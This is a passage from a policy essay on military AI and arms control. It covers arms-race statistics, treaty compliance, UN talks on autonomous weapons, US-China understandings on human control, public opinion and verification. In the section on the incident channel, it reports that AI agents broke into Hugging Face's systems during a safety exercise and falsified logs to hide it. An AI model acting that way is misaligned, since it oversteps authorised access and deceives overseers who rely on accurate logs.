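|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 23 of 28 disputes (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl (1983) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample (1997) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller (2025) | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Wallace's result is an outlier. In the other studies, war is two or three times as likely after an arms race, though chance alone would produce a gap like Diehl's about three times in ten. Chance is very unlikely to explain Miller's gap, but he calls his measure of build-ups provisional. He also counts each pair of enemies separately, so one big war can supply several of his cases. All his pairs were already rivals, which suggests that rivalry alone does not explain the link. Sample reached a similar conclusion in 2012, finding that build-ups made war more likely between both rivals and non-rivals.

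Even so, 180 of the 200 wars in Miller's data began without a mutual build-up. If the 95 confrontations that followed a build-up had led to war only as often as the others, there would have been about 12 fewer wars. So even if build-ups caused the whole difference, stopping every arms race would have prevented only about one war in sixteen. The prevented wars could still include some of the worst, since the great powers were arming against each other before the First World War.

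Benmelech and Monteiro's *Military Spending and War* (2025) examined military spending in general, in 161 countries over 75 years. Countries that spent more were no more likely to be in a conflict over the next two or three years. Ten years after a 12 per cent rise in spending, the risk of conflict was 2 per cent lower than average, at about 25.5 per cent instead of 26. Most of that reduction came from fewer civil wars. The study found no clear effect on direct fighting between two states. It also found that wars were deadlier after a build-up, and that the risk of conflict fell for democracies that armed but rose slightly for autocracies.

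Benmelech and Monteiro point out that governments often arm because they expect trouble, which makes military spending look more dangerous than it is. Their results count against the view that arming brings either much safety or much danger. But the results may have little bearing on AI, because a new model could shift the balance of power without visibly changing a defence budget.

### Whether war is declining

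War appears to be becoming more common, which makes ending conflict altogether a less realistic aim. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counts conflicts that involve a government and kill at least 25 people in battle in a year. It recorded 65 of them in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). Eight were between states, also a record, compared with two in 2023. *Conflict trends*, an overview by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), notes that several dormant border disputes had turned violent.

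Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, up from 187,000 the year before, according to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026). The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for 94,700 of those deaths. Another 76,500 people died in deliberate attacks on civilians, more than five times as many as in 2024, mainly because of massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher.

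Governments are also spending more on their armed forces. World military expenditure rose for the eleventh year in a row in 2025, to $2,887 billion, according to SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026). It was 41 per cent higher than in 2016 after inflation, and its share of world income, 2.5 per cent, was the highest since 2009. Some of the fastest growth was in places where states feel threatened, as Rider and his colleagues would expect. Spending doubled in Europe over the decade, and Taiwan's rose by 14 per cent in 2025 as China stepped up its exercises around the island. In South America, where states seldom fight each other, spending grew by only 5.7 per cent in ten years.

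The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for optimism in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), measuring deaths against population. About 153,000 people died in battle in 2025, or roughly 2 in every 100,000, but one bad year does not refute his case. The Second World War killed 16.6 million in battle, according to the data in Clauset's *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). That is about 120 in every 100,000 people for each of the war's six years, a rate no later war has come close to.

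It is hard, though, to tell a lasting change from chance. Aaron Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, studied the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, an average of one every 1.9 years. He classed the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. Only five of these 24 large wars began after 1939.

If large wars broke out at random at the average rate for the whole period, we would expect 8.5 of them in 64 years, with about a 15 per cent chance of five or fewer. Five wars in that time therefore does not show that the rate has changed, especially since people picked out these years because they were peaceful. If the slower pace lasted for another century, there would be about 13 large wars in 164 years, and the chance of so few at the average rate would be only 3 per cent.

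Clauset's own model also accounts for the sizes of wars and gives a similar answer. In an interview for Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he estimated that it would take another 100 to 140 years before researchers could tell from the numbers alone that the long peace was different. He added that a model including who was fighting, where and why might need less time.

So the peace may be real, even though nobody can yet prove it. Michael Spagat and Stijn van Weezel (2020) found that wars became smaller after 1950, but only when they measured deaths as a share of world population.

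Even if large wars really have become less frequent since 1940, the slower rate still implies a 54 per cent chance that at least one will begin somewhere in the next ten years. Most countries would not be involved, but a government planning its forces a decade ahead cannot be sure its country would stay out.

### Conquest

Hathaway and Shapiro, who defend the Kellogg–Briand Pact, focus mainly on wars of conquest. According to a book review in Bunk, they calculate that these wars occurred every ten months on average between 1816 and 1928, but only about once every four years in the past seven decades.

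The timing is open to dispute. According to *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, a review in *Humanity*, Hathaway and Shapiro's own data show the area of conquered land falling from decade to decade after the 1890s. Extending their first period to 1928 obscures the fact that the decline started well before the pact. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, also looks for the norm against conquest earlier, among the imperial powers of the nineteenth century.

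Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, questions how far conquest has declined. States now rarely try to conquer whole countries, but they still seize small areas, preferably with few inhabitants and no garrison, and then try to avoid a war. Altman's later book covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 and traces many of them to domestic politics, concern for image and military officers' ambitions, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). Hathaway and Shapiro could also cite his data, because violent bids for territory have fallen from about one a year to almost none, excluding small islands and unpopulated areas, as The Economist reported.

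Altman concludes that conquest changed because war declined, and that states are more careful to avoid land grabs likely to start a war than to respect borders. If so, fear of a destructive war restrains would-be conquerors more than the law does. A weapon that made victory look quick, with few losses, would weaken that restraint. AI-guided drones might have that effect, or they might help a small garrison hold out.

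### Promises without an enforcer

Defenders of international law often point out that states keep most of their treaties even though nobody can force them to. Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in the 1990s that most breaches come from vague wording or a lack of means to comply, so governments need help more than punishment. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states may comply because their treaties require little of them.

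They defined the depth of a treaty as how far it moves states from what they would have done anyway. If a navy plans to build ten ships, it will comply with a limit of twelve without changing its plans. A limit of six could achieve a great deal, but it gives the navy a reason to cheat, so the other side needs a stronger threat of punishment. SALT I fits this account, since both governments kept to the limits on launchers while adding thousands of warheads. The INF Treaty required much more, and Russia's cheating came to light only after the inspections had ended.

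Comparing a treaty's members with outsiders does not solve the problem, because governments tend to sign treaties that require what they already intend to do. Suppose a ban on some weapon has no effect. Of 100 states, 80 do not want the weapon and sign the ban, but one of them later builds it. Of the 20 that do not sign, ten build it. About 1 per cent of members and 50 per cent of outsiders end up with the weapon, so the ban appears to work even though it changed nothing.

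Researchers who try to correct for this can still disagree. Beth Simmons (2000) found that governments which formally accepted the International Monetary Fund's rules against currency restrictions were more likely to follow them. Jana von Stein (2005) argued that the effect mostly reflected which governments chose to sign. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins used a different correction and replied the same year that signing did make a difference.

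Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu addressed the same problem for nuclear weapons in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate its willingness to make such commitments, and controlled for this when comparing members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with non-members. Members were still less likely to seek nuclear weapons. This is some of the best statistical evidence that an arms treaty restrains states. But a government's general willingness to sign treaties is an imperfect guide to whether it secretly wants nuclear weapons. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all ran nuclear weapons programmes while they were members.

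The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also a poor test of whether countries keep promises that nobody enforces. International inspectors visit its members' nuclear plants, and in the 1970s the United States pressed two members, Taiwan and South Korea, to stop work that could have led to a bomb. The United States had great influence over both because it helped to defend them.

Alliance promises are harder to keep in war, when keeping them can mean heavy losses. Alan Sabrosky (1980) looked at wars from 1816 to 1965 and found that allies honoured their commitments only 27 per cent of the time. Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell (2000) checked exactly what each treaty required and when, and found a rate of about 75 per cent for 1816 to 1944. Molly Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) extended the count to 2003 and found a rate of 50 per cent overall, with 66 per cent before 1945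 and 22 per cent afterwards.

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann also found that states kept 78 per cent of their promises to stay neutral, but only 41 per cent of those to defend an ally and 37 per cent of those not to attack each other. Promises not to attack are the closest of the three to the appeal to stop fighting.

Selection can make alliances look less reliable than they are. Aggressors usually avoid countries whose allies seem reliable, so the alliances tested in war are mostly the doubtful ones. Suppose 80 of 100 alliances are reliable, and aggressors challenge four of these and eight of the 20 unreliable ones. Only four of the 12 challenged alliances would hold. Researchers would report that 33 per cent of alliances hold, although 80 per cent would have held if challenged.

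### Outside guarantors

Civil wars offer a rough test of Hobbes's claim that promises need a stronger power behind them. Barbara Walter (1997) reported in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* that from 1940 to 1990, 55 per cent of wars between states ended through negotiation, but only 20 per cent of civil wars did. She attributes the difference to disarmament. States can keep their armies after making peace, but the sides in a civil war usually have to disband or merge theirs, and a side that gives up its weapons is at the mercy of any that has kept some.

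Walter found that negotiations succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, whatever the two sides' aims, ideology or ethnicity, and usually failed when none did. In Rhodesia, for example, Britain supervised the change to majority rule in 1979 and 1980, and about 1,300 Commonwealth troops monitored the ceasefire while the guerrillas gathered at assembly points.

The number of settlements is small, and outside powers may prefer to guarantee the ones that already look likely to last. But Walter's explanation fits the commitment problem well, and it is relevant to treaties between rival states. The more thoroughly rivals have to disarm, the more they resemble the two sides in a civil war. Complete disarmament would probably need a guarantor, while a limit that left both sides able to defend themselves might not.

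Virginia Page Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) offers some hope for states that keep their armies. She studied ceasefires in wars between states from 1946 to 1997 and found that peace lasted longer when the agreements included practical arrangements, such as demilitarised zones, peacekeepers and joint commissions to handle complaints. Because enemies might make such arrangements only when peace is already likely, Fortna accounted for how decisively each war had ended and how often the two states had fought before, and the link remained.

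Peacekeepers and commissions can show who broke the terms and stop an accident from growing into a war, though they cannot overpower a state determined to fight. Rivals in military AI could use that kind of help, but a guarantor in Walter's sense is harder to find, because no outside power could force the United States or China to keep an agreement.

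## What governments are agreeing on military AI now

The United States and China have so far made each other very few enforceable promises. As of December 2026, no treaty dealt specifically with military AI. The laws of war cover every weapon, including those that use AI, but the rules governments have written for AI usually exempt armed forces. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts them, and the Council of Europe's AI convention of the same year excludes national defence.

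Russia has made the same exception for military uses. In late November 2026, a UN General Assembly committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, Kommersant reported. The resolution calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and opposes a monopoly by a few states and companies. It explicitly excludes military uses, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). A few days earlier, Russian diplomats had obstructed talks in Geneva on AI weapons.

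### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023, and the full Assembly then votes on it. These resolutions are recommendations and bind nobody. The recent results come from the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) and, for 2026, The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*:

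| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The United States voted no in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office, but had not done so in 2024. China abstained in both later votes.

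Support has grown slightly. The First Committee voted 156 to 5 for the resolution in November 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), so the resolution gained seven votes in committee within a year. The states also asked for more in 2026, when they called for negotiations. In 2025 they had asked only for work on a draft text "with a view to future negotiations", according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

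Those negotiations would take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China and Israel. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts met for ten days a year to work out the elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, which might or might not be binding. The group agreed on a text on the night of 4 September 2026. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

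The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes a preparatory meeting held the following week, where the group's chairman, Robert in den Bosch, described the text. He said it defines the weapons in general terms and affirms that humanitarian law applies to them. The text requires enough human judgement and control to comply with that law. It also lists precautions for each stage of a weapon's life, on the principle that users must be able to understand what the weapon will do, and covers responsibility when something goes wrong.

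Russia and the United States considerably weakened the UN text on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version no longer refers to design and development, to ethics, or to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. According to the news agency RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on amendments and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. That requirement would probably have mattered more than any other provision for systems like Maven.

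Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that existing law was enough, that he had heard no convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. He agreed that humans should control the weapons but wanted each state to decide how, which would make a promise of human control hard to break.

The parties took up the text at their Review Conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on firm rules, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked for a binding agreement by the end of the year. On 21 November the delegates agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). They put off deciding whether it would be legally binding. The experts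 may recommend that it be, so a treaty is still possible, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

### How one state can block a treaty

The CCW works by consensus, so any one party can stop a decision by objecting, as WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. By September 2026, 76 states wanted negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier. Of these, 70 were CCW parties, enough for a majority in an ordinary vote of all 128 parties. Even if each party had only an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting, the chance that none would object is 0.99^128, or about 28 per cent.

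The rule also covers procedure. On the first morning of the Review Conference, Russia objected to letting observers such as the European Union and campaign groups take part in the debate, which kept the parties from adopting an agenda. They spent much of the week in closed, informal talks. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes Russian diplomats doing much the same at the annual meeting two years before the conference. The 2025 meeting had no general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

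It is less clear how much Russia alone prevented. A diplomat quoted in HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* said only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, replied that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia. Reporting by The Guardian, relayed in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, supports him. Diplomats told the paper that the American delegates looked for a compromise while the Russians stalled, but the United States would not commit to a binding treaty. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement.

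In 2025, France and Germany were among the 42 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. The two positions are compatible, because states can negotiate a text that isn't binding. One draft at the Review Conference proposed negotiations on a protocol that would essentially have written down how existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons, with new rules only "where appropriate". So without Russia, the conference would probably have opened negotiations, but several of the states that build the weapons would still have resisted new limits.

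Britain and Russia both told the preparatory meeting that the CCW was the best place for the subject. Because the CCW works by consensus, anything it adopts has the consent of the main military powers, but it has restricted no new type of weapon since the 1990s.

States that lost patience with the CCW have negotiated separate treaties before, banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. The mine ban still influenced the United States, which kept to most of its terms for years before sending mines to Ukraine in 2024. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the mine ban because they fear a Russian attack. A ban on autonomous weapons among willing states would have the same weakness, because its members would give up a weapon that the neighbour they most fear could keep.

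### Votes and declarations on military AI

Autonomous weapons are only part of military AI. The First Committee approved two other resolutions in November 2025, and the full Assembly adopted them in December. One, on military AI in general, passed by 167 votes to 5, with Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Burundi against. It only arranged informal discussions in Geneva, so the United States was voting against even discussing the subject in that setting. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that US delegates said in October 2026 that the UN was the wrong place to debate "superintelligence in the military domain". The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general.

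In the other resolution, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the command and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Britain, France, Russia and the United States voted against it. Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their votes show that these nuclear powers would rather make this promise in their own words than accept it from the Assembly, not that they want to hand those decisions to machines.

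Governments have also tried voluntary declarations. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries endorsed a call to action, including the United States and China. In Seoul in 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of more than 80 countries signed, and neither the United States nor China did, according to Gamereactor's *USA og Kina nekter å undertegne internasjonal erklæring om militær kunstig intelligens*. The next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027.

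The text that so many countries declined to sign at A Coruña was mild and had no legal force. It said that humans should remain responsible for AI-driven weapons, that chains of command should be clear, and that states should be open about their oversight where possible. Officials there still worried that a government that restrained itself would fall behind rivals that did not. This is prisoner's dilemma reasoning, and they applied it even to a promise that would hardly have restrained anyone. Strained relations between the United States and its European allies also made governments hesitate, so fear of China or Russia may not explain all of the missing signatures.

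### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon advance faster than people's ability to control it. He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" when he hosts its summit in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four principles: humans should stay in control of AI systems and be able to intervene, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should assess how companies manage those risks, and the public should benefit.

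Burnham based his warning on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. The institute wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. In several of the race models, a shared danger of this kind should make rivals willing to hold back.

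So far the compact is a proposal with no agreed text. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, summarising a Politico investigation, says that few people know what form it will take and that it would need the approval of both the United States and China. One official described the approach as almost a coalition of the willing. Such a coalition could produce common standards for companies in the countries that joined, but it could not end a race between two countries that had not joined.

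In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the United States has one, according to WFTV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The American counterpart to Britain's institute has an annual budget of about $10 million, an eighth of the British institute's, according to the same report.

None of Burnham's four principles mentions weapons, and Britain has been more cautious about agreeing to limits on them. It signed the declaration at A Coruña, but it voted against the resolution on nuclear command before Burnham took office, and in November it argued against binding rules on autonomous weapons. A government can consistently want tight control of laboratories and few restrictions on its army. But other states may find it harder to accept a rule that humans must always control AI from a government that will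 not make that rule legally binding for autonomous weapons.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have dealt with military AI mainly in meetings between their presidents. None of the results is a treaty:

| Date | What they agreed | Where they put it in writing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Each government's account of the meeting |
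| September 2026 | To hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents | Each government's account, in different words |
| September 2026 | To sign a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries | China's account |
| November 2026 | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Nowhere |

The 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping required neither country to give up much. A leader has strong reason to stop a machine from starting a nuclear war on his behalf, whatever his rival does, so neither side has much temptation to cheat. The statement also covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. *War on the Rocks*, an American defence magazine, points out in a 2026 essay that AI could mislead leaders before that decision, through false warnings or advice that favours escalation. According to the essay, a false intelligence report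 generated by AI nearly "started a war" between America and China in the spring of 2026, while American forces were fighting Iran.

When Xi visited Washington in September, Trump agreed to what the White House calls the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese account includes the statement that "AI must be kept under human control". The American passages quoted in *War on the Rocks* mention views, risks and benefits but do not include this principle.

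VOA, the American government's broadcaster, asked several specialists what the incident channel might carry. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that each side should warn the other when an AI agent breaks into computers in the other's country. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models have already broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems, during a safety exercise, and falsified logs to hide the break-in. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the two governments would concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

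The channel needs a lot of preparation before it can do this. Triolo said that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one tells the other. He thought that how long the channel lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A government that reports an accident reveals something about what its systems can do. Coe and Vaynman found the same difficulty with weapons inspectors, though with the channel, the state reporting the accident chooses what to disclose.

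As the summit ended, Trump told reporters that the talks would not slow American work and that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said that a country in the lead does not open up its technology to the other side. In his view the Chinese wanted limits because they were behind.

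Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and counted this among the trip's main achievements. VOA reports that the agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the agreement between Trump and Xi. Bessent said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The second version would hardly affect present practice, since presidents and generals still decide whether to start a war, but the first would require much more because it would cover each strike within the war.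 American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the opening day of the war, or one every 86 seconds. Many officers shared that work, but whether they were meaningfully involved in each decision depends on how long they had and whether they could refuse.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless the two sides specify which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommends. He expects AI mistakes to keep killing people until a catastrophic one forces everyone to reconsider.

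### China's position

In public, China asks for more international control than the United States does. At the Security Council in September, Chinese representatives called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety, while the American representative rejected global governance, according to the Russian technology site CNews. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing view served certain major powers' attempts to preserve their technological dominance. A 2021 Chinese position paper warned that military AI could lead to miscalculation and escalation. At the Geneva conference, China was among the states that said they supported a new protocol or were open to one.

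China abstained on the autonomous weapons resolutions of 2025 and 2026 and declined the last two REAIM declarations. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls its stance "carefully cultivated ambiguity". In a 2022 working paper for the CCW, China proposed prohibiting only autonomous weapons that combined several alarming features, including being impossible to stop once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would allow almost everything now in development.

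The United States leads and refuses to slow down, while China is behind and recommends restraint. Roussel and colleagues' model might suggest the reverse, because in its Subversion world fear of catastrophe persuades the leader to pause while the laggard races. Despite its calls for restraint, China has not slowed its own programme, and a limit that froze an American lead might appeal to Beijing less than one that let China catch up first. Trump may be right that China's calls for limits serve its interests, but that would not make them insincere, because a state that is behind has good reason to want limits and may also fear the technology.

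Meanwhile the United States is trying to widen the gap. On 16 November, days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said that China could buy nothing better than Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip, and only under licence. He added that China was ordering few H200s as it tried to build its own chips. He saw no conflict between the restrictions and the understanding on human control.

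Export controls can slow a rival without its consent, which is why they appeal to Washington. They also give China a grievance and a reason to make its own chips. In the RAND model, a country that thinks its rival intends to keep it permanently behind will put a lower value on coming second, and so will gain more by racing.

### Confidence-building or arms control

The essay in *War on the Rocks* argues that the September agreements are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They do not limit either country's AI or change the balance between them, and neither country can verify the other's compliance or punish violations. The essay argues that arms control is probably not possible yet, partly because of the familiar obstacles of civilian uses and secrecy, and partly because governments will not readily limit a technology whose military value they cannot yet estimate.

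This is plainly correct for the dialogue and the incident channel, but it need not be a criticism. Rivals who are racing hard can still have a common interest in not fighting by accident. As late as 2016, Barack Obama used the Cold War hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The essay adds that departures from agreed habits can serve as an early warning. A rival could notice, for example, if a government that usually reports incidents stopped doing so.

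The November understanding is harder to classify. A promise not to let machines begin major military actions would count as arms control because it would limit how weapons are used. But it would do little to build confidence, because neither government has said how the other could tell whether a human was involved. For now the understanding has no written text, and the public knows of it mainly from an American cabinet member who has described it inconsistently.

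Washington and Beijing could strengthen their understanding with little effort. They could publish a sentence that both accept and name the decisions it covers, without showing each other any equipment. If they would not do even this, the understanding was probably never worth much. If they did, it would show only that they can agree where they have least to lose. Agreement would be harder on drones whose radio links the enemy is jamming, because an army that insists on human control may lose the drone.

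Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the September summit may already have achieved nearly as much as the present relationship allows. The United States is ahead, and China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither sees a reason to stop where it is. Fearon's argument about holding out for better terms leads to the same expectation. But the leaders returned to the subject within two months and, if Bessent is right, went further than before.

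### What the public wants

The polling company Ipsos asked adults in 28 countries about autonomous weapons in a survey for Stop Killer Robots, published in 2021. About six in ten opposed the use of weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, and about one in five supported it. Between 50 and 60 per cent were opposed in the United States, Russia, Britain and China. India was the main exception to majority opposition. Ipsos surveyed people online, so its Chinese and Indian respondents were more urban and better educated than their countries' populations as a whole.

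American voters also say they want treaties. In 2024, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefed several thousand of them on arguments for and against a set of proposals. About 80 per cent then favoured working towards a treaty to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and nearly as many favoured an international agency to regulate large AI projects. Majorities of both Republicans and Democrats supported both ideas. In Britain, 60 per cent of people YouGov polled in early 2025 favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. ControlAI, the group Miotti runs, commissioned that poll and had an interest in the result.

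Evidence from China is thinner. In 2023, researchers working with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences surveyed several hundred people about a Western open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Around nine in ten wanted ethics and safety rules for every large model, but only about a quarter supported the pause. The sample was small, and the survey was about companies' models, not weapons. Still, the results suggest that in China, as elsewhere, people can want AI to be safe without wanting to stop its development. Neither this survey nor the Ipsos one included a question about whether Chinese people would accept a treaty with the United States.

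Governments have not followed these majorities very closely. In the Ipsos survey, around seven in ten respondents in Turkey and Germany opposed autonomous weapons, some of the largest majorities, yet both governments argued in November 2026 for a non-binding agreement. The American administration voted against negotiations that most American voters appear to want. People can have an opinion about autonomous weapons without ever basing a vote on it, while generals and arms companies follow the issue constantly.

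Public opinion has mattered more when campaigners made governments uncomfortable and those governments could do without the weapon. Both conditions helped produce the mine ban, which Britain, France and Germany joined. AI is becoming a larger political issue. Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how much its prominence had grown since he became prime minister in July, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the US Congress, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. Bessent presented the understanding with China as a major achievement, which suggests he expected Americans to like it.

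But support for restraint depends on what people believe other countries are doing. The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested this on Americans in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). They became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when told that other countries were doing so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Any government that wants to build these weapons can make both arguments, and other countries are already developing them.

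## Whether limits on AI could be checked and enforced

Even if Americans were willing to give up autonomous weapons as long as other countries did, their government would want to verify that those countries had done so. How much it could check depends on the kind of AI. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the machines that train the most advanced models contain more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. A state can find and count sites this large. But a drone that needs a person to approve each strike may look identical to one that doesn't, and its owner can remove that requirement overnight with a software update.

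### Why drones are harder to limit than data centres

Nearly all military technology has civilian counterparts, yet states have managed to limit some of it. To explain why they limited some technologies and not others, *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 weapons technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons. It assesses how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, which depends on what the equipment looks like, how its makers develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they could convert it. It also assesses how widely armies and businesses use each technology, because an inspector who checks a widely used technology will also learn about much else.

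| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell from civilian equipment | Few obstacles to a limit: long-range missiles since 1970 | Inspectors would learn too much, but spying may be enough: warships |
| Hard to tell from civilian equipment | Limits need close inspection, which states can tolerate: nuclear fuel plants | The "dead zone", where limits fail: drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 |

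The dead zone also includes motor vehicles and modern biotechnology. Of its five technologies, only biotechnology has an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

Technologies can move between these groups. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States would not accept a freeze on missiles without inspecting both. By the early 1970s, the missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. American intelligence could tell them apart, and negotiators stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for SALT I, but the changes in how missiles and space rockets were built and launched also made the satellite images easier to interpret.

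By contrast, the superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and both armies and companies were coming to depend on satellites. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to verify a ban would reveal too many secrets.

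Vaynman and Volpe's list leaves out technologies that only improve other weapons, which would include most military AI, but they think most of what they left out belongs in the dead zone. An autonomous drone is an especially strong candidate. Even with the drone in hand, an inspector would have to read its software to tell whether it was autonomous. Reading the software might show him how to defeat the drone, and the owner could load different software after he left. An army could keep records of who approved each strike, but it would also control those records.

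A large data centre resembles a nuclear fuel plant in that outsiders can find it but have to be let in to learn what is going on inside. Data centres are harder to check in one respect, however. An enrichment plant has little to do with the rest of a country's economy or army, while a data centre may serve banks, hospitals and generals on the same day.

### Counting the chips

In the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), scientific advisers consider computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because advanced AI requires it. A limit on advanced training would therefore begin with each state declaring its AI chips and their locations.

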